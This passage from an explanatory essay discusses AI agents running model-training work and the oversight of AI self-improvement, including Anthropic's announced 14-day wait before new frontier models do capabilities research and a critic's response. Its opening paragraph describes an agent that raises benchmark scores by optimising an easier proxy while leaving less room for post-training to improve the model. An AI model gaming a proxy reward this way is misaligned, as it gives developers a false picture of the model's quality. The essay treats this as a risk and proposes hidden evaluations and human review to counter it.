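An agent could also score well without making a better model. *No Second Run* warns that a run can gain benchmark points while leaving less room for post-training to improve the model. For example, a team can add fine-tuning data too early, or the model's answers can become less varied and give reinforcement learning less to learn from. No single score measures this room for improvement, so the developer has to reward the agent for something easier to measure, and the agent may improve that measure instead. A developer can reduce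 the risk by hiding some evaluations from the agent and having people check its choices after fine-tuning. But in a flagship run, the developer may discover the problem only when training is nearly over.

### Anthropic's 14-day limit

Some companies have started to limit what new models may do in research, however well they perform. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not use a new model that advances the frontier of what AI can do for capabilities research, or work on making future AI models more capable, in the first 14 days after training it. Older models can continue this work. He called the wait an experiment and a small first step. Amodei also lists speed limits on AI systems improving themselves among five principles for legislation, and he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times.

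Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer wholly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI systems began rapidly improving their successors, an assumption he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, and less if the waits overlapped with other preparation. Even so, the rule prevents a new model from starting work on its successor the day its training ends.

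Anthropic's aim is to slow self-improvement, but a wait could also give a developer time to test a new model's judgment. An examiner could test the model on past decisions within hours, since the outcomes are already known. The model could also make 59 fresh predictions about ablations of SmolLM3's size, which take about a day and a half each. The ablations could run in parallel, using about 18,000 GPU-hours and costing roughly $35,000. But a flagship run takes about 100 days, so even a 90-day wait would be too short to check a prediction about one.
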